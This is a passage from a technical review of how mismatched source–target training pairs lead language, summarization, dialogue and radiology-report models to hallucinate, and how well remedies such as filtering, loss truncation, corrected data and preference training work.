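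Smaller mismatches have to affect more of the training pairs before they harm translation. Briakou and Carpuat (2021), in *Beyond Noise*, report that 40% of sampled French–English pairs from Wikipedia match only approximately. They started with well-matched pairs and altered a few words in some of them, by making a word more general or more specific, replacing a phrase, or deleting one from either side. Most of these changes had no significant effect until they were made to at least half the pairs. The BLEU score was 30.9 with no pairs altered and between 25.2 and 27.5 with every pair altered. The models trained only on altered pairs were also less confident and more often got stuck in repetitive output.

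Deleting a phrase from the source creates an information imbalance, but Briakou and Carpuat did not count additions in the output, so their experiment can't show whether the models learned to invent phrases. They also labeled the mismatched words in the training pairs, then marked every word as matched when translating. This improved quality and confidence, although training only on well-matched pairs was already very effective.

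### Four patterns of wrong pairs

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether particular kinds of mismatch produce particular kinds of hallucination. They made four versions of a training set, each with the same 160,000 German–English pairs plus 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, added in a different pattern. They trained the same kind of model on each version and had each model translate 21 German sentences.

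| Pattern of the wrong pairs | Output for the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Every source and target different | 7 unrelated to the source |
| 21 targets, each with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, of which 8 were exact copies of a training target |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 with repeating phrases |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The memorized wrong target every time |

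One of the 21 sentences describes an unpleasant situation to avoid in the future. The model trained on repeated targets translated it as a football player's comment about a victory. The model trained on repeated sources produced a rambling sentence about the US over the past two decades.

In the last two patterns, the models had seen the 21 test sentences in training, always with wrong targets, so their errors are unsurprising. The first two patterns are more informative because the test sentences were new to the models. The results also varied with translation direction. From English to German, the first two patterns caused only three and two hallucinations, and repeated sources caused ten outputs with repeating phrases.

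The mixture argument accounts for the differences fairly well. If a model has seen 1,000 unrelated targets for one source, the source provides no information about the target, and the model falls back on generally common words. If the same 21 targets appear repeatedly, each keeps a substantial probability as a whole sentence, so the decoder can output one of them intact.

On the ordinary test set, BLEU stayed between 33.3 and 34.0, compared with 33.7 for the model trained without wrong pairs. This is partly because the wrong pairs came from a different collection than the clean ones. The training data had mostly correct translations for sentences like those in the ordinary test set, but mostly wrong ones for sentences like the 21. A modest overall rate of mismatch can therefore make a model hallucinate on one kind of input without much effect on its average score.

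Developers use models' translations as extra training pairs, so these errors can also spread to later models. Raunak and colleagues used their models to translate a million English sentences into German. An automatic detector flagged 7,280 probable hallucinations from the model trained on repeated targets and 12 from the one trained on repeated wrong pairs. The detector missed most repeating phrases, so it undercounts some kinds of error.

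### Memorized sentences and unfamiliar subjects

Translation models also hallucinate even when their training pairs match. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different random subsets of the clean data and measured how much better they translated each sentence when it was in their training set. A large difference means the models had memorized the sentence. The researchers then added a common word to the start of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others. The translation changed completely for 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the others.

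Many of the memorized pairs are unusual but correct, such as repeated eating noises translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", so removing mismatched pairs wouldn't prevent these failures. The gap depends on how one measures memorization, though, and it shrank to 8 against 4 when Raunak and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference translation.

Unfamiliar subjects cause far more hallucinations. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on software, law, subtitles and the Koran. Annotators found hallucinations in 33% to 35% of those translations, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts. One model translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

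Wang and Sennrich attribute part of this to exposure bias, in which one early error leads to more. After the first few words, their standard model gave random medical sentences about the same probability per word as the correct translation, so once it had started a medical warning by mistake, the source would do little to correct it. Wider beams increased hallucinations, from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50 in one model. Searching for the most likely sentence avoided invention in the college example, but here it made the model more likely to produce a stock sentence.

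To reduce exposure bias, they continued training with minimum risk training, in which a model writes several translations and learns to favor the ones that score best against the reference. Hallucinations fell from 33% to 26% in the better of their two models. Reduced exposure bias may not explain the whole drop, because this training also replaces imitation with a reward for good translations.

The rest may come from a lack of usable information. A model trained only on medical German can extract little from a religious text, so it produces a typical medical sentence instead. More varied training pairs would help more here than better-matched ones.

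### Pretrained language models

Modern language models learn a lot about translation before anyone fine-tunes them on translated pairs. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that 32 pairs were enough to train Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to translate well in 11 directions. Such a small set mainly shows the model what the task is, so random errors in the pairs may matter less.

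*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) supports this for translation. Replacing 40% of the French targets with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2's BLEU score only from 52.0 to 50.4. The same kind of noise hurt question answering more, lowering a score for overlap with the correct answer from 85.7 to 73.9. That score was lower still at 30% noise, at 52.2, so the results may vary a lot between training runs. Neither score measures hallucinations directly.

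Regular patterns in the training data can still harm these models' performance. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 only on translations into English, it became noticeably worse at translating into other languages, apparently because it learned to write English as part of the task. Using low-quality machine translations as targets also hurt performance, especially in languages the model already handled well.

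Missing information in the source seems unlikely to explain the hallucinations that remain. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) identified 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them also did so in other languages. If these sentences lacked something a translator needs, they should cause hallucinations in many languages. Between 60% and 80% of the hallucinations in the study contained repeating phrases, much like the output Raunak and colleagues produced by pairing one source with many targets. However, this similarity doesn't prove that mismatched pairs were the cause.

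## News summaries and conversation based on documents

In one of the most widely studied summarization datasets, about three-quarters of the summaries contain something the article doesn't support, even though a summary should need nothing beyond the article it summarizes. This imbalance comes from how the dataset's creators obtained the summaries.

### Summaries cut from the article

In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues studied. The code of each article's web page labels the introductory sentence, so they could use that sentence as the target and the rest of the article as the input. XSum has 226,711 of these pairs, and the articles average 431 words and the targets 23.

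An article can be incomplete without its introduction. One target reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The input starts with the authorities explaining where "the incident" took place. Later sentences mention the plane, the deaths and Lisbon, so a model can still work out what happened, but for many other articles the missing fact appears nowhere in the input.

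About 36% of the words in XSum targets do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for a similar dataset from CNN. Many of these words are paraphrases, so missing names are a better sign that a target contains information the article lacks. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) found in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that 21% of the named entities in XSum's training targets were missing from the article, compared with 3.5% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

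### How often models added facts

Maynez and colleagues measured both the imbalance in XSum and its effect on models. They collected five summaries of each of 500 test articles, one by the journalist and four by models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported span in each summary. In the table, a summary counts as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common.

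| Writer | Adds to the article | Misrepresents it | Either | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist (the target) | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% | Not checked |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer pretrained on other text | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 7.8% |

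Overall, the models were unfaithful about as often as the journalists, which the mixture argument predicts. But while no model added facts more often than the journalists did, every model misrepresented the article more than twice as often. Imbalance can explain the additions, but the misrepresentations probably come from misreading the article.

The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true. Depending on the model, only about 3% to 11% of them were. This is probably a slight underestimate, because all three annotators had to agree that a summary was true. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' summaries were factual. If they were, the models had learned the journalists' habit of adding facts without having the journalists' knowledge. The pretrained model was right most often, probably because it had learned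 some of the missing facts in pretraining.

All four models used beam search, which avoided naming a college in the worked example but left most of the additions in place here. One likely reason is that a news introduction has to include who did what, and often where, so it can't stop before the uncertain part.

Checking outputs against the source, as Kalai and Vempala suggest, also had a limited effect. For each article, Maynez and colleagues used a classifier to pick the summary, out of four models' summaries, that the article was most likely to support. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, the best model's rate, to 31.5%. For many articles, probably none of the four summaries was faithful.

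### Is rewording the real problem?

XSum also requires much more rewording than other datasets, and that rewording alone could cause errors. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences overlap less with the source.

The types of error help separate the two explanations. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined summaries from BART trained on XSum and found that 60% of the errors were additions. For models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14% of summaries contained errors, and most of the errors were misrepresentations. One such summary described two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in a hospital after a trip there. Rewording and merging sentences can easily produce a mistake like that, but it is harder to see why they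 would make a model add a name that isn't in the article.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) comes closer to a direct test. It divides XSum's training pairs into about 50,000 clean ones and 150,000 noisy ones, whose targets name something missing from the article, then mixes them in different proportions while keeping the training set the same size. As the share of noisy pairs rose, the models produced fewer factual entities, but their ROUGE scores went up because ROUGE measures overlap with the journalists' summaries. This is good evidence for the imbalance explanation, though the clean and noisy pairs come from different articles, which may differ in other ways. The experiment also measured whether entities were factual, not whether the article supported them.

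### Skipping the targets with the highest loss

Developers have mainly tried to fix such data by skipping suspicious pairs during training, filtering them out beforehand, or ignoring only the unsupported words.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, skip pairs during training. They started with Gigaword, a dataset of news text and headlines. In a sample of 300 headlines, 35% contained new facts. One said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, for example, when the text gave no day. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so a high loss can serve as a cheap warning sign. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

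1. Train the model on all the pairs in the usual way. Losses are uninformative early in training, and even a bad target can teach fluent writing.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 pairs and find the cutoff that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but skip every pair whose loss is above the cutoff. Recalculate the cutoff after every 10,000 pairs.

They justify this with the total variation distance (TV), which measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text. It is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. If p_t is the training distribution without the skipped fraction c, and q is the model, then:

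TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ q) + 2c + c²

Fitting the remaining pairs well therefore limits how easily the model's text can be told from human text. But TV can't exceed 1, so the bound adds no information once c passes about 0.41, and Kang and Hashimoto used 0.6 for the headlines. TV is also the wrong target for faithfulness, because headlines that no judge could tell from human ones would add facts 35% of the time. The method can make a model more faithful than its data only by moving it away from the human distribution.

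The case for loss truncation therefore rests on the experiments. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article.

| Headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, choosing among the likeliest tenth of samples | 3.79 |
| Human | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, top-k sampling (k = 2) | 3.29 |
| Ordinary training, unrestricted sampling | 2.96 |

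The top score combines a new training method, truncation, with a new decoding rule, and Kang and Hashimoto did not rate an ordinary model with the same rule. Changing only the decoding rule raised the ordinary model's rating from 2.96 to 3.51, so decoding may account for much of the gain. In a fairer comparison, with unrestricted sampling for both models, truncation raised a general quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Choosing among only the most likely samples cut diversity to 0.12.

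Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that loss truncation on XSum reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported name, date or number only from 76.9% to 72.6%. After one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.043 for good targets and 0.049 for bad ones, too similar for a cutoff to separate them. Unsupported entities were easier to predict than supported ones, with an average loss of 0.95 compared with 1.35.

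This makes sense if the additions are routine. A model soon learns to predict routine additions, so they have a low loss. Loss truncation therefore removes the surprising additions and keeps the predictable ones, which a model is most likely to reproduce. However, Flores and Cohan started with a BART model already trained on XSum, so memorization could also have lowered some of the losses.

They had more success with medical reviews from Cochrane. Some of the expert-written summaries say "The evidence is current to" a certain date, although the input doesn't give the date. Models trained on these summaries learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates. Loss truncation reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported entity from 69.3% to 42.7%, and basing the cutoff only on the losses of entity words reduced it to 20.6%. But the second method also lowered ROUGE from 44.7 to 21.8, so its summaries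 shared much less wording with the experts'.

### Filtering by name

Nan and colleagues clean the data before training. A program finds the named entities in each target and looks for them in the article. It accepts partial matches, such as "Obama" for "Barack Obama", and ignores dates and numbers because they can take many forms. If a name has no match, the program deletes the sentence that contains it. XSum targets have only one sentence, so the program discards the whole pair, and it removed about a third of the dataset this way.

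They trained BART five times each on the original and the filtered pairs. Filtering cut the share of names in the outputs that did not appear in the article from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference, fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. For one article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, the model trained on the original pairs compared them with people in the UK, which the article never mentions. The model trained on the filtered pairs wrote instead that the desire for coffee may be in our DNA.

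The original model's rate of 6.4% is far below the 21% in its training targets, partly because Nan and colleagues tested only on articles whose introductions passed the filter. A model that adds names mainly where the article seems to lack them would rarely do so on these articles. The effect on ordinary articles could be larger or smaller.

Stricter filters lower ROUGE scores more. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) kept only 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 training pairs, and the ROUGE-1 score of PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer, fell from 47.6 to 44.5. Part of that drop occurred because the model made fewer guesses that happened to match the reference summaries.

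Flores and Cohan got a much smaller benefit from a similar filter. They removed almost half of the XSum pairs, including those with unsupported dates and numbers, but the share of outputs containing an unsupported entity fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%. Their model had already been trained on the unfiltered pairs, which may partly explain why it still produced unsupported entities. Their measure may also be too strict. It flagged 68% of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, whereas Nan and colleagues found that more than 99% of the names in such summaries appeared in the article.

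### Ignoring only the unsupported words

A filter throws away a whole sentence because of one name. Goyal and Durrett keep the sentence but leave the unsupported words out of the loss:

loss = −Σ Mᵢ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Mᵢ is 1 if the article supports the word yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Unlike the WikiBio experiments that deleted words from targets, this method leaves the target's grammar intact, because the model still receives the masked words as input when it predicts later ones.

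Setting M is the hard part. Their detector predicts whether the article supports the link between each pair of grammatically linked words. When they trained it on artificial errors, such as swapped names, it was barely better than chance at recognizing real errors on XSum. When they trained it on 2,000 summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked by hand, its accuracy was 79%. It found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported.

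| Training on XSum | Words flagged as unsupported | Factual, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Masked words | 23.7% | 46.5% |

The human ratings are better evidence than the detector's results, since the same detector also chose which words to mask, but they cover only 50 articles. More than half of the ratings for the model trained with masking were still negative. That model again started from a BART model trained on all of XSum. Masking also doesn't teach a model what to write instead. If the detector masks "Ohio State" but not "played in college at", the model still learns to write the unmasked words, which have to be followed by the name of a college.

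### Replies that go beyond the snippet

In conversation, the other speaker can ask for something that the source doesn't contain. Wizard of Wikipedia is a dataset of written conversations in which one crowdworker wants to learn about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies with help from a Wikipedia snippet. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists judge 200 of the wizards' replies and 200 from each of three models trained on them. They did the same for CMU-DoG, which has conversations about films, and TopicalChat, which covers more subjects. The table gives the share of replies with unsupported content.

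| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

DoHA is a version of BART that attends to the document through a separate mechanism. CTRL is GPT-2 with tags that steer it toward objective, well-supported replies, much like Filippova's hallucination knob. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the tags brought CTRL's hallucination rate well below the human rate, but 42% of its replies were supported but unhelpful. Most of these copied large parts of the snippet without responding to the other speaker.

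Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the unsupported content in their training data. The evidence is clear for GPT-2 but mixed for the other models. With 200 replies per group, a difference of less than about nine points could be due to chance, so the only other clear case is DoHA on TopicalChat. The human rate on Wizard of Wikipedia may also be too low. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 of the wizards' replies found unsupported content in 74.4%, though they may have applied a different standard from the linguists.

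### Why a model might exceed its data

Imitation alone can't explain GPT-2's result, and decoding may also have raised the rate. The models used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 60%, and samples only from those. If 62% of replies began with "I" and led to a personal remark, the model would begin every reply that way. Nucleus sampling can thus make a majority pattern universal, as greedy decoding did in the college example. But if the unsupported replies began in many different ways and the supported ones did not, nucleus sampling would make unsupported replies rarer. Dziri and colleagues suspect that random sampling introduces errors that the most likely reply would avoid.

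Decoding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All three models used the same decoding rule, yet GPT-2 and DoHA differed by almost 13 points on Wizard of Wikipedia. With unrestricted sampling, Kang and Hashimoto's headline model scored well below the human rating. A model that had learned its data perfectly would have matched that rating, so theirs must have learned to add more than the human writers did.

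A better explanation for GPT-2 may be that it used the snippet poorly. Among the human replies, 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content and 19.7% were entirely unsupported, compared with 15.2% and 66.0% for GPT-2. People often combined a fact from the snippet with a remark of their own, whereas GPT-2 often ignored the snippet. If GPT-2 could extract little from the snippet, the training pairs were more imbalanced for it than for a human reader. DoHA's smaller increase fits this explanation, since DoHA was designed to use the document better.

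### Rewriting the replies

For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers correct the wizards' replies in about 5,600 conversations. In one, a speaker who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard professes to love surfing and describes the thrill of riding a wave. The corrected wizard explains that it is only a virtual bot and offers a fact about surfing from the snippet. If the snippet did not answer a question, the workers had the wizard say so and share something relevant. They were not allowed to copy passages from the snippet. They also edited the other speaker's next line if it no longer made sense.

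The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia as a whole. Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on either the original or the corrected replies and had people judge 200 outputs from each condition. The original replies in the last two rows came from TopicalChat and CMU-DoG.

| Test conversations | Unsupported, trained on original replies | Unsupported, trained on FaithDial |
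|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |

This is some of the strongest evidence in the report so far that the targets matter, because the model was the same, the corrected training set was only about a third as large, and the improvement carried over to datasets the workers had never edited. Correcting the replies also worked better than using methods meant to compensate for bad ones. On the FaithDial test, T5 trained on the original replies still produced unsupported content in 42.5% of its outputs with loss truncation and 44.2% with CTRL's tags.

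Among the faithful replies on the FaithDial test, raters scored those from the model trained on corrected data higher for cooperation (3.63 against 2.97 out of 4) and engagement (2.33 against 1.72). On TopicalChat, however, this model scored lower on both than the model trained on TopicalChat.

Besides changing the balance of the pairs, the corrections taught the model to admit ignorance, which deleting the additions would not have done. That probably matters a lot in conversation, where a model has to reply even when it lacks the answer. In a sample of 45 corrected dialogues, nearly half contained a question that the snippet couldn't answer. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing additions and how much from teaching the model to admit ignorance.

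Models do not always amplify the unsupported content in their training data. T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia had an unsupported rate of 48.0%, well below the 71.4% that Dziri and colleagues found in the dataset. But when T5 was trained on FaithDial, 23.2% of its replies contained unsupported content, compared with only 5.6% of the corrected replies it was trained on. The imbalance remaining in FaithDial is too small to explain that gap. T5 may have misread some snippets or added information from pretraining.

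### Newer models

Today's general-purpose models, which don't learn to summarize mainly from BBC introductions, have much lower error rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, a Vectara test in which a language model uses human-annotated examples to look for unsupported content in summarization, question answering and writing from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. Stronger models have since replaced most of these, and Vectara has introduced a harder summarization test aimed at models such as GPT-5. The reliability of these rates also depends on the judge's accuracy, and the FaithJudge paper acknowledges that automatic detectors still struggle to identify unsupported content accurately.

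Results on the older datasets allow a rough comparison with models from 2020. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports how often two of Meta's open Llama models wrote unfaithful summaries.

| Model | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | SAMSum (chat messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 17% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64% | 70% | 83% |

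The larger model was unfaithful on 25% of XSum articles, compared with 73% to 79% for the models that Maynez and colleagues tested. The error rate on XSum is also no longer far higher than on CNN and the Daily Mail, as one would expect if the old gap came from the BBC introductions used as targets and not from the articles. But the smaller Llama model was unfaithful on 70% of XSum articles and nearly as many from CNN and the Daily Mail. A weak model can apparently have error rates like those of 2020 without learning them from imbalanced training pairs, so some of the improvement since then must come from better reading comprehension.

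## Radiology reports and image descriptions

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's earlier scans and describe what has changed. If a training pair contains only the new X-ray and the report, the target report includes facts from scans that the model never receives. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that calls a collapsed lung "new from prior exam", which no one could tell from a single scan.

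Most reports compare the current scan with an earlier one. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 reports with their X-rays. They found at least one of 18 keywords, such as "unchanged" or "previous", in 76.3% of the reports. The count includes a few false matches, such as "degenerative changes", which describes the current scan.

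Models trained on single X-rays learn to write comparisons with earlier scans. Given only one scan, one of Kang's models generated a report that described the "interval placement" of a catheter, meaning placement since the last scan, and a decrease in the fluid around the right lung.

### Editing the reports

Ramesh and colleagues removed the comparisons from the targets. They edited 103 reports by hand, trained a small language model on most of them to label each word "keep" or "remove", and ran it on the whole collection. Occurrences of the keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some sentences lost their verbs, leaving fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

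They then retrained an existing report system on the edited text and concluded that it produced far fewer invented comparisons. They support this with examples but don't give the rate of invented comparisons in its outputs before and after retraining. The system picks existing reports or sentences that best match the X-ray instead of writing new ones, so a comparison deleted from the collection can't appear in its output. The experiment therefore can't show what a model that writes new text would learn from edited targets.

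Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, did test such a model. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports. It rewrote "Consolidation has worsened" as "Consolidation is present", and deleted lines that contained only a comparison. They started with a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR and continued its training in two ways. One was ordinary imitation of the edited reports. The other, direct preference optimization, used both versions of each report:

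loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the edited report, y⁻ is the original, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favors the edited report over the original more strongly than the frozen copy does. Lines that are the same in both reports count half in one variant and not at all in another. The last column below comes from an expert check of 33 cases.

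| Further training | Reports that mention an earlier exam | Such lines per report | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 1.34 | 64% |
| Imitation of edited reports | 56.0% | 1.28 | 61% |
| Preference, all lines equal | 27.4% | 0.42 | 64% |
| Preference, shared lines count half | 20.9% | 0.28 | 85% |
| Preference, shared lines ignored | 25.2% | 0.39 | 70% |

Training the model to imitate the edited reports did not help, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem. This is not strong evidence against the imbalance explanation, because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references from the edited reports. The researchers had also chosen reports containing the letters "compar", which have more comparisons than most. By an estimate from their counts of edited lines, between 1.0 and 1.7 comparison lines per report remained. The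 model was already writing 1.34 per report, so imitating these targets should have changed little.

Preference training is less affected than imitation by careless editing. A comparison that GPT-4 failed to remove appears in both the original and the edited report, so preference training gives the model little or no reward for writing it, while imitation rewards it in full.

### Supplying the earlier scan

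The opposite remedy is to give the model what the radiologist had. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model, can receive the current front and side views, the previous front view and its report, and three sections of the current report, which give the reason for the scan, the technique, and the earlier scans the radiologist consulted. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, trained versions without some of these inputs and withheld the same inputs from the full model at test time, so both wrote from the same material.

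The test used 2,181 cases in which an earlier scan existed. A language model, which had been 96% to 98% accurate in checks, counted the reports that made a comparison.

| Withheld at test time | Also withheld in training | Supplied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scan and comparison section | 75.8% | 38.6% |
| Earlier scan only | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Comparison section only | 86.4% | 71.2% |
| Nothing | | 85.6% |

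The top row is the closest thing in medical imaging to the test the imbalance claim needs. The two models had the same targets and the same inputs at test time, but the one trained on balanced pairs made about half as many comparisons. The mixture argument also predicts the other model's rate of 75.8%. A model that can't tell whether an earlier scan exists should match the rate for the whole dataset, which is about 75%, rather than the 91.8% rate at which radiologists made comparisons in these particular reports.

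The result was even clearer for side views. Radiologists mentioned them in 35.6% of the relevant reports. A model trained without side views or the technique section mentioned them in 36.1%, while a model given both in training but neither at test time mentioned them in only 5.1%.

The training data probably explains why comparisons remained at 38.6% when mentions of side views almost disappeared. About half the examples came from a private collection that included side views but no linked earlier scans. If its reports also refer to earlier scans, as seems likely, the full model still learned from many imbalanced pairs.

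Supplying only part of the missing information can lead a model to invent the rest. A model that received the comparison section but no earlier scan, in either training or testing, made comparisons in 82.8% of its reports. The section indicates that the radiologist looked at an earlier scan, but it usually doesn't include the findings from that scan. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses the section to determine whether to write about change, but needs the earlier scan to describe the change correctly. Banerjee and colleagues also included this section in their prompts when it was available, so the input contained a cue for some of their model's inventions.

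Kang and colleagues found a similar effect with MedGemma-4B, an open medical model. They trained one copy on single X-rays and another with side views, earlier scans and written clinical context, then tested both on single X-rays. With the extra inputs in training, the share of outputs containing words such as "stable", "worsened" or "new" fell from 22.9% to 10.7% for detailed findings and from 43.8% to 25.8% for summaries. A score for clinical accuracy on the main test set hardly changed. Because the extra inputs were all added together, the experiment can't show how much the earlier scans contributed. Some of the counted words can also describe a single scan correctly.

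### Suppressing comparisons at the time of writing

Developers can also discourage comparisons with earlier exams without changing the training pairs or retraining the model. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's internal activations for pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one with comparisons and one without. They used the differences within the pairs to find a direction in the activations associated with comparison language. They then tried to remove medical content from that direction, so that suppressing "unchanged" wouldn't also suppress "pneumonia". While the model writes, the method shifts its activations to discourage comparisons.

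The table lists the remedies. The studies counted comparisons differently, so the relative reductions are more informative than the rates, but even the reductions are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Study | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of partly edited reports | Banerjee and colleagues | 51.6% | 56.0% | None |
| Preference training | Banerjee and colleagues | 51.6% | 20.9–27.4% | 47–60% |
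| Earlier scans in training | Bannur and colleagues | 75.8% | 38.6% | 49% |
| Fuller context in training, findings | Kang and colleagues | 22.9% | 10.7% | 53% |
| Fuller context in training, summaries | Kang and colleagues | 43.8% | 25.8% | 41% |
| Steering while writing | Li and colleagues | 0.237 (score) | 0.189 (score) | 20% |

Preference training did at least as well as supplying the earlier scan, but it teaches a model to avoid comparisons altogether. Li and colleagues make the same objection to editing the targets. A model that never sees a valid comparison in training can't learn to make one when a doctor provides the earlier scan. Steering avoids this problem because developers can switch it off, but it had the smallest effect.

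When an earlier scan exists, giving it to the model seems like the best remedy, since comparisons are a large part of what doctors want from a report. Newer systems have started to do this. The prompt in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the earlier X-ray and its findings only for patients who have them, which also lets the model learn when not to make a comparison.

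A model that receives both scans can still compare them incorrectly. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares several models on the same pair of X-rays from a patient on antibiotics. Harrison.Rad and GPT-5.4 correctly described the worsening, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large collection of fluid and reported two catheters that weren't there. Harrison.Rad's developer chose this single case, so it can't be used to rank the models, but the errors concern things visible in the images. According to the report, subtle changes, such as a fracture that was hidden on the earlier scan, remain harder to catch in a single pass, so the developer's production system reads each scan separately and then compares the results.

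### Distances without a scale

Reports also include measurements, most often the position of a breathing tube. In one of Bannur's examples, the radiologist put the tip about 3.7 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, while MAIRA-2 and Google's Med-Gemini both gave 4.5 cm. Neither model had any information about the scale of the image, so Bannur and colleagues regard the figure as invented. One would expect two separately trained models to give the same wrong number if both had learned a typical value.

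Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCheXcker* that tube positions make up 78% of the measurements in reports. Their correction system made the reported distances more accurate for all 11 report-writing models they tested. At least some of the missing information must therefore be recoverable, even if those models don't have it in a usable form.

### Descriptions finer than the model's vision

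With ordinary photographs, the missing fact is often in the picture, but the model can't make it out. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into a limited number of tokens, and a language model writes from them. MAIRA-2's encoder, for example, cuts an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 squares and produces one token for each. The language model can't use a detail that the encoder loses, even if a person can see it clearly in the image. Granstedt and colleagues make a similar point about scanners, that later processing can't restore a relevant detail the device never measured.

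Training descriptions can easily include finer detail than the image encoder captures. GPT-4 wrote many of the descriptions used to train LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from human captions and lists of objects with their positions, without seeing the pictures. Such a list may include a cup at the back of a room, even if the cup fills only a fraction of one of the square patches into which the encoder divides the image.

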